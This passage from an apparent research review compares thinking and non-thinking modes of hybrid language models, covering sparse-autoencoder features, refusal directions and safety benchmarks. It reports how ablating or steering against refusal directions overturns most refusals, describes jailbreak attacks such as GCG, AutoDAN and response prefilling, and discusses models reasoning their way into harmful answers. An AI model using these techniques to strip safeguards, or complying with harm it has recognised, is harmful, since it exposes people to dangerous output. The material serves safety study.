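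Matching all the features this way would still need a baseline, because SAEs learn different features even when the model and data are the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia-160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Top-k SAEs, which Cheng and colleagues used, depended more on the starting weights than the older type did. Most features might therefore differ between two SAEs trained on thinking mode alone.

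The features an SAE learns also depend on how much text it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features closely matched the reference, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of text, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well while sharing few features.

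Cheng and colleagues trained their two SAEs with different settings as well as different amounts of text. The thinking SAE made four passes over its data in batches of 1,024, and the other made three passes in batches of 128. If the batch sizes are in tokens, the other SAE had about 3.6 times as many weight updates, on fewer tokens.

The mismatch may be smaller for dominant features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different starting weights. Under a looser matching rule that compares only decoder vectors, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. The features that rarely reappeared were active less often and contributed little to reconstruction. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE, which suggests that the SAEs divided that region up differently.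 A feature as prominent as 4416 is therefore more likely than most to have a recognisable counterpart.

Activation sizes aren't comparable between the two dictionaries either. An SAE rebuilds an activation as

$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $b$ is a constant. Doubling $z_i$ and halving $d_i$ leaves the result unchanged. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing the length of every $d_i$ at 1, but even then, one dictionary may use a single feature where the other divides the same content among three. A peak of 75 in one and 60 in the other doesn't mean that the model represents anything more intensely when it thinks.

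### Features that detect words

The two SAEs also learned from different text, which averaged roughly 1,050 tokens per problem with thinking and 630 without. Since the thinking sequences were 1,024 tokens long, many of them probably stopped before the model reached an answer. That matters because *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) found that SAE features that seemed to separate good reasoning from bad mostly tracked whether the response contained a complete answer.

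A more general problem is that supposed reasoning features may respond to the words that accompany reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested for this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), covering 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, including a Llama model distilled from R1. For each combination, they picked the 100 features whose activations differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into the web text.

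This was enough to raise the activation of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the distilled Llama, it was 77% on one dataset and 59% on the other. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. If only effects of at least 0.8 are counted, the range for the main models falls to 23–66%.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had passed this test. They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected, write text that fitted the guess but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase passages of reasoning. For every feature, Gemini found non-reasoning text that activated it and reasoning text that didn't, so none of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

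The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose an activation consists of a cue, such as the word "wait", along one direction, and a reasoning component spread over $m$ others:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

Here $v_1$ is the cue direction, and $g$ is random with an average squared length of 1. An SAE with a standard sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. With $a = 5$, $b = 10$, $m = 400$ and $\lambda = 2$, the cue shrinks from 5 to 4 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The reasoning component is twice as long as the cue, but each of its 400 coefficients has a typical size of only 0.5, so it keeps about 1% of its squared length. The SAE keeps most of the cue and discards nearly all the reasoning, even though its dictionary contains every direction needed to represent both.

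This result is for an idealised SAE. In the experiments, Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples and then judged the outcome itself. The main results also include no feature already known to represent something abstract, so it's unclear whether any feature could have passed. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning might be spread over many features, which their tests of single features would miss. Still, their results are good evidence that a difference in activation between reasoned and direct text isn't enough to identify a reasoning feature.

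Wang and colleagues found that hybrid models such as Qwen3-8B rarely write words like "wait" with thinking off. A feature that simply detects "wait" could therefore work identically in both modes and still look exclusive to thinking. Feature 4416 could be one of these. A simple test would be to insert "Wait, let's see" into direct answers and encode them with the thinking SAE.

### How many features are shared?

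No published study appears to have applied the same SAE to both modes of a hybrid model and reported what share of features the modes have in common. The nearest evidence comes from crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single activation but a separate decoder vector for each model. If the vector is much longer for one model, the feature belongs mainly to that model.

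Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on R1-distilled Qwen models and their base models, including the 7B model that Cheng and colleagues later studied. The crosscoders' training text was half reasoning and half general. Most of the 32,768 features were shared by both models, though the paper gives no percentage, and the number of features fell exponentially as they became more specific to one model. Those more specific to the distilled model included features for self-correction and checking calculations.

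*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for an R1-distilled Llama 8B and its base model. The two models again shared most features, and none of the 50 features that most promoted the word "wait" belonged only to the base model.

These results make it plausible that one model's two modes also share most of their features, since the modes don't even differ in weights. But crosscoders tend to exaggerate sharing, because their standard design favours shared features over exclusive ones, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) gives an example. Its crosscoder classed 18,940 features as shared between two models with different architectures, but for some of them the two decoder vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.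 Separately trained dictionaries instead exaggerate differences, making even identical activations look different.

Some evidence also comes from prompts that ask for reasoning. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used a single SAE for each model to find a feature that differed between step-by-step and direct prompts, then amplified it under the direct prompt. On the mathematics test GSM8K, a Gemma 3 model's accuracy rose from 8.4% to 74.0%, and its average answer grew from 6 tokens to 243. The feature therefore has a strong effect under a prompt that normally gets a direct answer. As with steering along the think direction, the gain came with written reasoning.

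### Comparing the modes with one dictionary

Public SAEs already allow a better test. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs from the Qwen Team, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six are base models, but the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is post-trained and can run in both modes. The Qwen Team trained the SAEs on pretraining text, so they may represent long chains of thought poorly. A new SAE trained on equal amounts of text from each mode would be better still.

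The first measurement would be the share of variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct in each mode:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A much higher value in one mode would suggest that the dictionary lacks features for it. A few tokens with enormous activations can distort the comparison, however. In Qwen3-8B they occur mostly at the start of the text, so they make up a larger share of a short direct answer than of a long chain of thought. Researchers should leave them out, or report the error with and without them, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does.

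The next step would be to compare how often each feature is active in each mode. Zhu and colleagues' fixed-text method would separate the effect of the mode marker from the effect of the words. If a feature is equally active in both modes on the same text but much more active in text the model writes in thinking mode, the difference comes from what the model writes.

If each mode already has its own SAE, researchers can match features between the two by decoder similarity. They also need to train a second SAE for each mode, with different starting weights, to see how many features match within a mode. Suppose 40% of features match between two thinking-mode SAEs. A 37% match between the modes would then suggest that they have nearly the same features, while 10% would suggest a real difference. The training text and settings would have to be comparable too.

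A decoder match doesn't show that two features are active on the same tokens, because the encoder determines when a feature is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how an SAE can learn the right vector for a feature whose activation is almost never among the top k. Researchers can check whether two features are active together by correlating their activations on paired inputs, as *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) did for images and text. Here, each pair would be the same tokens read in both modes.

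Finally, researchers would need to suppress the same feature, by the same proportion, in both modes. They should start suppressing it at the answer, which both modes produce, and cover the same number of tokens in each. Length matters. Troitskii and colleagues steered only the first 100 tokens because steering the whole response lowered its quality. Suppressing a random feature that is active equally often would show how much damage any such intervention does. If suppressing feature 4416 changed direct answers more than this control did, the model would be using that feature in both modes, even if it was rarely active with thinking off.

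## Refusal directions with and without reasoning

Most of the evidence on whether interventions carry over between modes concerns refusal. A model that answers directly has to start refusing or complying with its first word, but one that thinks first could decide at any point in its reasoning. A direction that controls the decision in one mode may therefore act too early or too late in the other.

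### A single direction in chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, all of which answered without a separate chain of thought. For each model, they compared average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the template tokens between the request and the answer, and kept the difference-in-means direction that worked best on a validation set. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction largely stopped these refusals, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too.

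The ablation did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on two multiple-choice tests and a school mathematics test changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that "refusal direction" describes only what the vector does. The vector might represent harm or danger rather than the decision to refuse, and the distinction matters for a model that can detect the harm long before it answers.

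Even without reasoning, the effect of ablating the refusal direction depended on the context. After ablation, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of a benchmark's requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B (79.2% with it, 74.8% without). Switching between thinking and non-thinking modes could also change the effect.

A model can have more than one refusal direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) confirms that one dimension is enough to control safety refusals, but reports that several distinct directions work about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five dimensions were not enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, yet steering along them produced much the same trade-off between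 refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The thinking and non-thinking modes could therefore yield different refusal directions even if each direction worked in both modes.

### How much the reasoning decides

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four models that reason before answering: two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the hybrid Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and GPT-OSS-20B. They collected 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts from five benchmarks, and added 500 more borderline prompts for the analysis in this subsection. Each model wrote five chains of thought (traces) per prompt and five answers per trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a specific and convincing harmful answer).

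If a model had already decided by the end of the prompt, it wouldn't matter which trace came before the answer. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two standard deviations (SDs) for each prompt:

$$\sigma_{\text{prompt}} = \text{SD}(\text{all 25 scores}), \qquad \sigma_{\text{trace}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{SD}(\text{the 5 scores from trace } j)$$

If the outcome depends on the trace, answers from the same trace should agree with each other more than answers from different traces do, which makes $\sigma_{\text{trace}}$ smaller. These are the averages over all prompts:

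| Model | $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ | $\sigma_{\text{trace}}$ | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Some of this fall would occur even if the trace had no effect, because an SD based on five scores tends to be smaller than one based on 25. Suppose one answer in 25 scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0. The SD of all 25 is 0.20. The SD within a trace is 0.40 for the trace containing the 1 and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08, a fall of 59% with no influence from the reasoning. For a prompt with evenly split answers, the fall from this artefact is only about 12%. The averages for the first three models therefore overstate the effect of the trace by an unknown amount, but the 93% fall for GPT-OSS-20B is too large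 for the artefact to explain. Shuffling the answers among the traces for each prompt would show how large the artefact is.

Individual prompts provide stronger evidence. For one prompt, Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten answers from each of five traces by the distilled Llama model. All ten answers from a given trace got the same score, and the scores for the five traces were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. This pattern would almost never arise by chance, even given that the researchers had looked for prompts like this one.

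A probe at the end of a prompt like this can't predict which answers will be refusals. The activations there are the same for all 50 answers, so the probe gives them all the same score, although 30 are refusals and 20 are not. At best, it is right 60% of the time. A team that wants to predict individual refusals in thinking mode has to read at least some of the reasoning.

### Decisions in the first sentence

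To find out where in the reasoning the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and had the model continue ten times from each cut. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the outcome depended almost entirely on the trace.

In the distilled Llama model, the outcome often stopped varying after the first sentence. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning had average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 across 15 continuations each. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank more gradually over the whole trace.

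Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function. The comparison can't establish distillation as the cause, because GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and OpenAI trained it to reason about safety policies in its chain of thought. The paper doesn't present this analysis for Qwen3-8B, so we don't know whether the refusal decision comes early or late in a trained hybrid.

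The timing affects both probes and interventions. If the first sentence of the reasoning has already determined whether the model refuses, steering that begins at the answer has to overcome all the reasoning written since.

### Ablating refusal while the model reasons

Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed two refusal directions for each model with reasoning on, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and the other from all the reasoning tokens. For both, they contrasted cases that the model consistently refused with cases where it consistently complied, whereas Arditi and colleagues had contrasted harmful and harmless instructions.

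The table gives the average score after ablation on 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse. A higher score means more harmful compliance. The table also gives the share of 487 held-out prompts that each model refused before and after ablation.

| Model | Score, end-of-prompt direction | Score, reasoning direction | Refused, no ablation | Refused, end-of-prompt direction | Refused, reasoning direction |
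|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.294 | 0.888 | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.819 | 0.713 | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.604 | 0.498 | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.562 | 0.519 | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

Neither direction is clearly better. The end-of-prompt direction scored higher in three of the four models on the 24 prompts, but the reasoning direction left fewer refusals in all four on the larger set, by one point or less in the two Qwen models. The gap was large only in the distilled Llama model, and a later experiment suggests that it came more from how the researchers computed the end-of-prompt direction than from where they took it.

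The two directions had low cosine similarity, and Yamaguchi and colleagues infer that several directions contribute to refusal in reasoning models. That fits the more recent finding that distinct directions can control refusal about equally well. But the two directions were read at different positions within thinking mode, so their low similarity isn't evidence about how similar the two modes are.

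The paper concludes that ablation works less reliably in reasoning models than in ordinary chat models. But it compares results across papers that used different models, prompts, contrasts and scoring, and some of the low scores have other explanations. Unfinished answers counted as 0, and 39.9% of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never finished when the end-of-prompt direction was ablated. The average over all outputs was 0.562, so the finished ones must have averaged about 0.94 (0.562 divided by 0.601). The ablation therefore often broke this model's reasoning but rarely left a refusal intact. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, also found a strong effect in the hybrid Qwen3-14B as it reasoned. Ablating a single direction raised harmful compliance from 11% to 91%. Ablating one direction can evidently be very effective in a reasoning model, at least when the direction is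 well chosen.

Ablation had larger side effects in reasoning models than in chat models. It typically lowered scores on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and BBEH Mini (a set of hard reasoning puzzles) by a relative 5–30%, with two exceptions among the 12 results. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

However, they measured the loss only when ablating the reasoning direction. That direction is averaged over whole traces, so, like the think direction, it picks up differences in content, and ablating it may remove more than refusal. The benchmarks are also much harder than those in the 2024 study and require long outputs, over which small errors can accumulate. We don't know whether ablating the end-of-prompt direction would reduce performance as much, or whether ablating either direction would do the same damage with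 thinking off.

### The same direction with the reasoning removed

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, come closest to testing one refusal direction in both modes. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 100 harmful requests, all of which the model normally refused. They computed the direction by contrasting refused harmful requests with harmless ones, and steered against it at one layer and every token. They steered the answer with the original reasoning held fixed, with no reasoning, and with reasoning that the model rewrote under steering. In a fourth condition, they kept the rewritten reasoning but turned steering off for the answer.

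| Reasoning before the answer | Direction used to steer the answer | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original | End of prompt | 39% |
| Original | End of reasoning | 43% |
| Empty | End of prompt | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | End of prompt | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | None | 48% |
| Empty | None | Not reported |

To see the effect of switching modes, compare 70% with 94%, since in both conditions the model writes everything after the prompt under steering. On that comparison, the direction carries over and acts more strongly with reasoning on. Yang and colleagues instead compare 39% with 70% and conclude that the chain of thought actively reinforces refusal. That fairly describes these particular traces, but in the 39% condition the model reasoned its way to a refusal without steering and was steered only while answering. Steering a model in thinking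 mode would normally affect the reasoning too.

The 24-point gap is unlikely to be noise, since the margin of error with 100 requests per condition is about 10 points. The classifier that judged compliance agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 sampled responses. Its errors could obscure a gap of a few points, but probably not one this large.

In thinking mode, steering seems to work both directly, through the activations, and indirectly, by changing the reasoning that the model writes and later reads. The rewritten reasoning without steering produced 48% compliance. Steering with the original reasoning produced 39%, and the two together produced 94%, which is close to the sum. When the reasoning is empty, steering can only work directly, which would explain the extra effect in thinking mode.

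This would make sense if the end-of-prompt direction mainly represents harm, as Arditi and colleagues thought possible. Steering against it from the start might keep the model from detecting the harm, so the harm never comes up in the reasoning. Steering after the trace has already described the request as harmful would have much less effect. Yang and colleagues found ethical reasons in unsteered traces that were missing from steered ones, but they checked only some examples and didn't test whether removing those reasons would change the answer.

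The higher figure may also be partly due to steering more tokens. A test could control for this by steering only the first few dozen tokens in each condition.

### Gaps in the comparison

The most obvious gap is the last row of the table, because the paper doesn't give the compliance rate without reasoning or steering. The model refused all 100 requests when it reasoned, but it might have complied with some of them without reasoning. If so, steering accounts for less than the full 70%.

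An earlier study suggests that the missing figure is small. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the same model an empty thinking block without steering, and it responded safely to 99.7% of 310 harmful requests. Those requests came from a different benchmark, so the result can't replace the missing control, but it makes it likely that steering accounts for nearly all of the 70%.

The 0% baseline with reasoning may also be too low. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same model gave harmful answers to 32% of requests from JailbreakBench, the benchmark that supplied Yang and colleagues' 100 test requests. Yin, Leong and colleagues used a different version of the safety classifier, which may explain part of the disagreement. If the true baseline were 32%, steering would have added fewer percentage points with reasoning (62) than without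 (about 70). It would still have overturned a larger share of refusals with reasoning (62 out of 68, or 91%) than without (about 70%). The conclusion that steering works better with reasoning therefore holds for the share of refusals overturned, but not necessarily for the percentage points added.

Each percentage is also the best result across all the layers that Yang and colleagues tried, which inflates it somewhat because the results are noisy. More importantly, the best layer may differ with and without reasoning, so the 70% and the 94% may come from different vectors. A strict test of transfer would choose the layer and strength in one mode and use the same ones in the other.

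How the direction is computed seems to matter as much as the mode. Yang and colleagues' end-of-prompt direction reached 94% in the same model where Yamaguchi and colleagues' did worst, at 0.294. Both came from a similar position, but Yang and colleagues used the final token instead of an average over several, contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones instead of refused with accepted ones, and subtracted the direction instead of projecting it out. The two studies also used different test requests and scoring. Given these differences, the low score is weak evidence that an end-of-prompt direction can't control refusal in this model.

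### Why reasoning can strengthen or weaken refusal

Yin and colleagues' other results seem to contradict the claim that reasoning reinforces refusal. They trained a probe on the last token of each text to tell refusals from ordinary answers, then applied it throughout the prompt and the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and levelled off during the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where the template closes the thinking block. When they cut the reasoning short, the score dropped less and the models refused more often. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that removing the reasoning under steering made the model refuse less often.

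The choice of requests probably explains the difference. Yang and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused after reasoning. Yin and colleagues included requests that the model complied with after reasoning, and cutting those reasoning traces short could prevent the compliance. Both results fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that different traces for the same request can lead to opposite outcomes.

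The sharp drop could also mislead monitoring, because a probe applied in the middle of the reasoning could show a strong tendency to refuse just before the model complies. Part of the drop might come from applying the probe to template tokens unlike those in its training set, but better-aligned models showed little or no drop at the same point. Yin and colleagues also found that disabling a small set of attention heads that lower the refusal score cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%, which suggests that the drop affects the model's behaviour and not just the probe's score.

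### What is missing for trained hybrids

For their "no reasoning" condition, Yang and colleagues forced the model not to reason, so the 70% figure might have been higher or lower in a model with a trained non-thinking mode. No published study appears to have applied the same refusal vector at the same strength to both modes of a model trained to have both.

Separate studies of Qwen3-8B cover refusal directions with thinking on and, apparently, with thinking off. Yamaguchi and colleagues' end-of-prompt direction cut the model's refusals from 60.0% to 8.5% with thinking on. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) also uses a refusal direction. That direction was apparently computed with thinking off, since it comes from the eighth-to-last prompt token and only the thinking-off template puts that many tokens after the user's request.

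If so, the direction isn't specific to either mode. The empty thinking block takes up only the last four tokens, so the eighth token from the end comes before the mode marker, and computing the direction there with thinking on would give the same vector. This holds if the direction is computed by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. If it is computed by contrasting refused with accepted requests, the vector could still change, because switching modes may change which requests the model refuses.

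For Qwen3, then, a researcher can obtain a single vector that is equally valid for both modes before steering anything, and the remaining question is how it affects each mode. A test would need an unsteered control in each mode, a comparison with a random vector of the same length, and a count of unfinished or incoherent outputs, which can easily pass for refusals, as the GPT-OSS-20B results showed. If the effects differed, steering only the answer in both modes would show how much of the difference comes from changes to the reasoning.

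The test doesn't have to produce harmful text. Adding the direction should make the model refuse harmless requests, as it did in Arditi and colleagues' chat models, and a researcher can count those refusals in both modes. That would show whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal in each mode. Ablation is still needed to test whether refusal depends on it. Reasoning might also lead the model to drop an unwarranted refusal. Adding the direction would then have less effect with thinking on, even though steering against it had a larger effect in that mode.

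## The same behavioural tests run in both modes

Behavioural tests are the easiest way to compare the modes, since a researcher only has to change a setting and rerun the same prompts. Most published comparisons give harmful requests to Qwen3 models, which usually answer more of them with thinking on. Some other model families answer fewer, and thinking protects most models against one kind of attack. Misplaced trust in bad statistics looks much the same in both modes, while thinking's effect on hallucination depends on the task and the type of error.

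### Harmful requests to Qwen3

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave three Qwen3 models 2,000 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a set of prompts worded to get around refusals. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, labelled the answers. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. The margin of error on each difference is about 3 points, so the 14B model's increase of 3.3 points only just exceeds it.

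The choice of prompts also affects the rate, even within one benchmark. In the same paper's main results, the 32B model had a rate of 35.2% on a random 250 WildJailbreak prompts, apparently with thinking on. That is about 6 points lower than the 41.5% reported above, a difference more than half the size of the gap between modes.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran four Qwen3 models on three sets of harmful requests. GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 to 5, and responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful.

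| Model | HEx-PHI, off | HEx-PHI, on | HarmBench, off | HarmBench, on | AgentHarm, off | AgentHarm, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 13.5% | 22.6% | 25.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 23.1% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 4.5% | 30.2% | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 10.5% | 15.3% | 17.3% | 21.2% |

Thinking raised the rate in all 12 comparisons. Some of the gaps are tiny. The 8B model's gap on AgentHarm comes from only two of the 52 requests in this version of the benchmark. The 32B model's gap on HarmBench is far too large to be noise. Its percentages fit 9 harmful responses out of 199 without thinking and 58 out of 192 with thinking, which suggests that a few responses went unscored. Even if all eight responses missing from the thinking run were safe, its rate would still be 29%.

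The 32B model is also the clearest case of a result that doesn't carry over. On HarmBench it was the safest of the four models with thinking off and the least safe with thinking on. On WildJailbreak it was again the safest of its group with thinking off and the least safe with thinking on, though the gap with thinking on was only 0.1 points.

The gain in ability does not predict the size of the safety gap either. Thinking barely changed the 30B-A3B model's accuracy on mathematics (41.7% and 42.1%) but nearly doubled its rate of harmful responses on HEx-PHI.

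The pattern is much the same when these models are attacked. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B on two benchmarks under four attacks. One attack, GCG, appends a string of odd characters that an algorithm has optimised to prevent refusals. Another, AutoDAN, evolves readable jailbreak prompts. The AutoDAN results are nearly identical for both benchmarks, although the requests differ, so one set is probably a copying error. If we leave out one of the two sets, attacks succeeded more often with thinking on in 25 of the remaining 28 comparisons.

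### Whether harmful reasoning counts

Another large survey, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models, including ten that the paper treats as hybrids. It gives a fourth set of figures for Qwen3-8B:

| Study | Requests | What counted as harmful | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | 2,000 from WildJailbreak | Llama-Guard-3-8B flags the answer | 35.4% | 41.4% |
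| Yan and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GPT-4.1 rates the response 3 or more out of 5 | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Yang | 400 from HarmBench, with GCG | Three language models all call it harmful | 13.0% | 26.0% |
| Li and colleagues | SorryBench, with jailbreak variants | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flags the answer or the reasoning | 8.8% | 15.6% |

The prompts and the judge together affect the score far more than the mode does, so a rate measured with thinking off in one study can't be compared with a rate measured with thinking on in another.

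The studies also differ in what text they scored. Mao and colleagues judged only the final response. Yang reports that keyword detection worked badly because words such as "illegal" in the reasoning triggered it, which implies that the scored text included the reasoning. In Yan and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 may have rated the reasoning too, since their example of a thinking-mode response opens with it.

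This matters because a thinking model can write something harmful in its reasoning and then refuse. Li and colleagues scored the two parts separately, which makes it possible to see how much of the gap comes from counting the reasoning:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, answer or reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
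| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |

For the three Qwen3 models, counting only the answers removes 58–69% of the gap. The paper reports that reasoning multiplies the 32B model's rate by 3.1, but the factor is 1.9 when only the answers are counted. Comparing answers alone is fairer because a direct answer has no reasoning to score, and scoring both the reasoning and the answer gives the classifier two chances to raise a false alarm. Harmful reasoning is still a problem if users can read it.

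The same figures show that the reasoning and the answer are only loosely connected. Subtracting the rate for reasoning from the combined rate gives the share of responses in which only the answer was harmful. By that calculation, between 38% and 59% of the Qwen3 models' harmful answers followed reasoning that the classifier had judged safe.

### When thinking makes a model safer

GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, gave fewer harmful answers with thinking on, however they were counted. On the two benchmarks with jailbreak prompts, Li and colleagues found the same for Seed-OSS-36B and both sizes of GPT-OSS, while openPangu-7B behaved like Qwen3. The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on how a developer trained the model, so a result from one family may not hold in another. The GPT-OSS comparison is less clean than the rest because these models have no trained non-thinking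 mode. The researchers skipped the reasoning by starting the response in the channel meant for final answers.

Thinking helps more consistently against an attack in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's response. A typical opening is "Okay, I need to come up with strategies to", followed by the harmful act. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the strongest version of this attack worked on GPT-OSS-120B 35.2% of the time with thinking skipped, but the model produced nothing harmful with thinking on. Most of the other models tested both ways also did better with thinking on.

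Li and colleagues attribute this to self-reflection, because a model that is still reasoning can notice the problem and change course. But the planted text also falls in different places, at the start of the reasoning in thinking mode and at the start of the answer in non-thinking mode, and a sentence in the reasoning commits the model to less. Planting the text at the start of the answer in both modes, after the model has finished its reasoning in thinking mode, would separate the two explanations.

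Model size may also matter, but the results conflict. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports that thinking made Qwen3-0.6B riskier, mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and the 235B model riskier again. Yang also found an increase in risk at 0.6B, but three other comparisons found increases between 4B and 32B, which doesn't fit a safer middle range. *SafeRBench* also scores how easily someone could act on a response, which may explain part of the difference. In Yang's results, thinking lowered the attack success rate only for Qwen3-1.7B, under an attack that puts an example of a harmful question and its answer before the real request. The rate fell from 75.6% to 55.2% on AdvBench and from 62.5% to 55.5% on HarmBench.

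### Recognising harm and answering anyway

To find the cause, Mao and colleagues had another language model check whether each chain of thought identified the risk in the request. In nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed, the model had identified the risk before answering, a pattern they call self-jailbreak. In 59% of these cases in Qwen3-32B, the model answered with a warning, and in 37% it reasoned that the request could be innocent, for example because the user might be a student.

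This doesn't establish that the reasoning caused the harmful answers. With thinking off, there is no reasoning text to check, and the model might detect the harm just as often and answer anyway. Yan and colleagues' probes give this some support. In Qwen3-4B, difference-in-means directions separated harmful from harmless requests in both modes. With thinking off, a direction between refused and answered requests also separated those two groups, especially at the token that closes the user's turn and inside the empty thinking block. But with thinking on, the two groups' scores overlapped when averaged over the reasoning.

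If a probe can detect harmfulness equally well in both modes, but the model refuses harmful requests less often in one, the probe could transfer perfectly between them and still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging over a long chain of thought can hide a signal that appears at only a few tokens. It also fits poorly with Yamaguchi and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B. Ablating a direction averaged over the reasoning removed most of that model's refusals, so some information about refusal must survive averaging there.

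Yan and colleagues propose that certain attention heads support refusal by attending to the empty thinking block. In the head they show, the first generated token attends mostly to the empty block when thinking is off and to the assistant tag when thinking is on. Part of this shift is unavoidable, since the thinking prompt has no empty block. The first generated token also begins an answer when thinking is off and a chain of thought when it is on.

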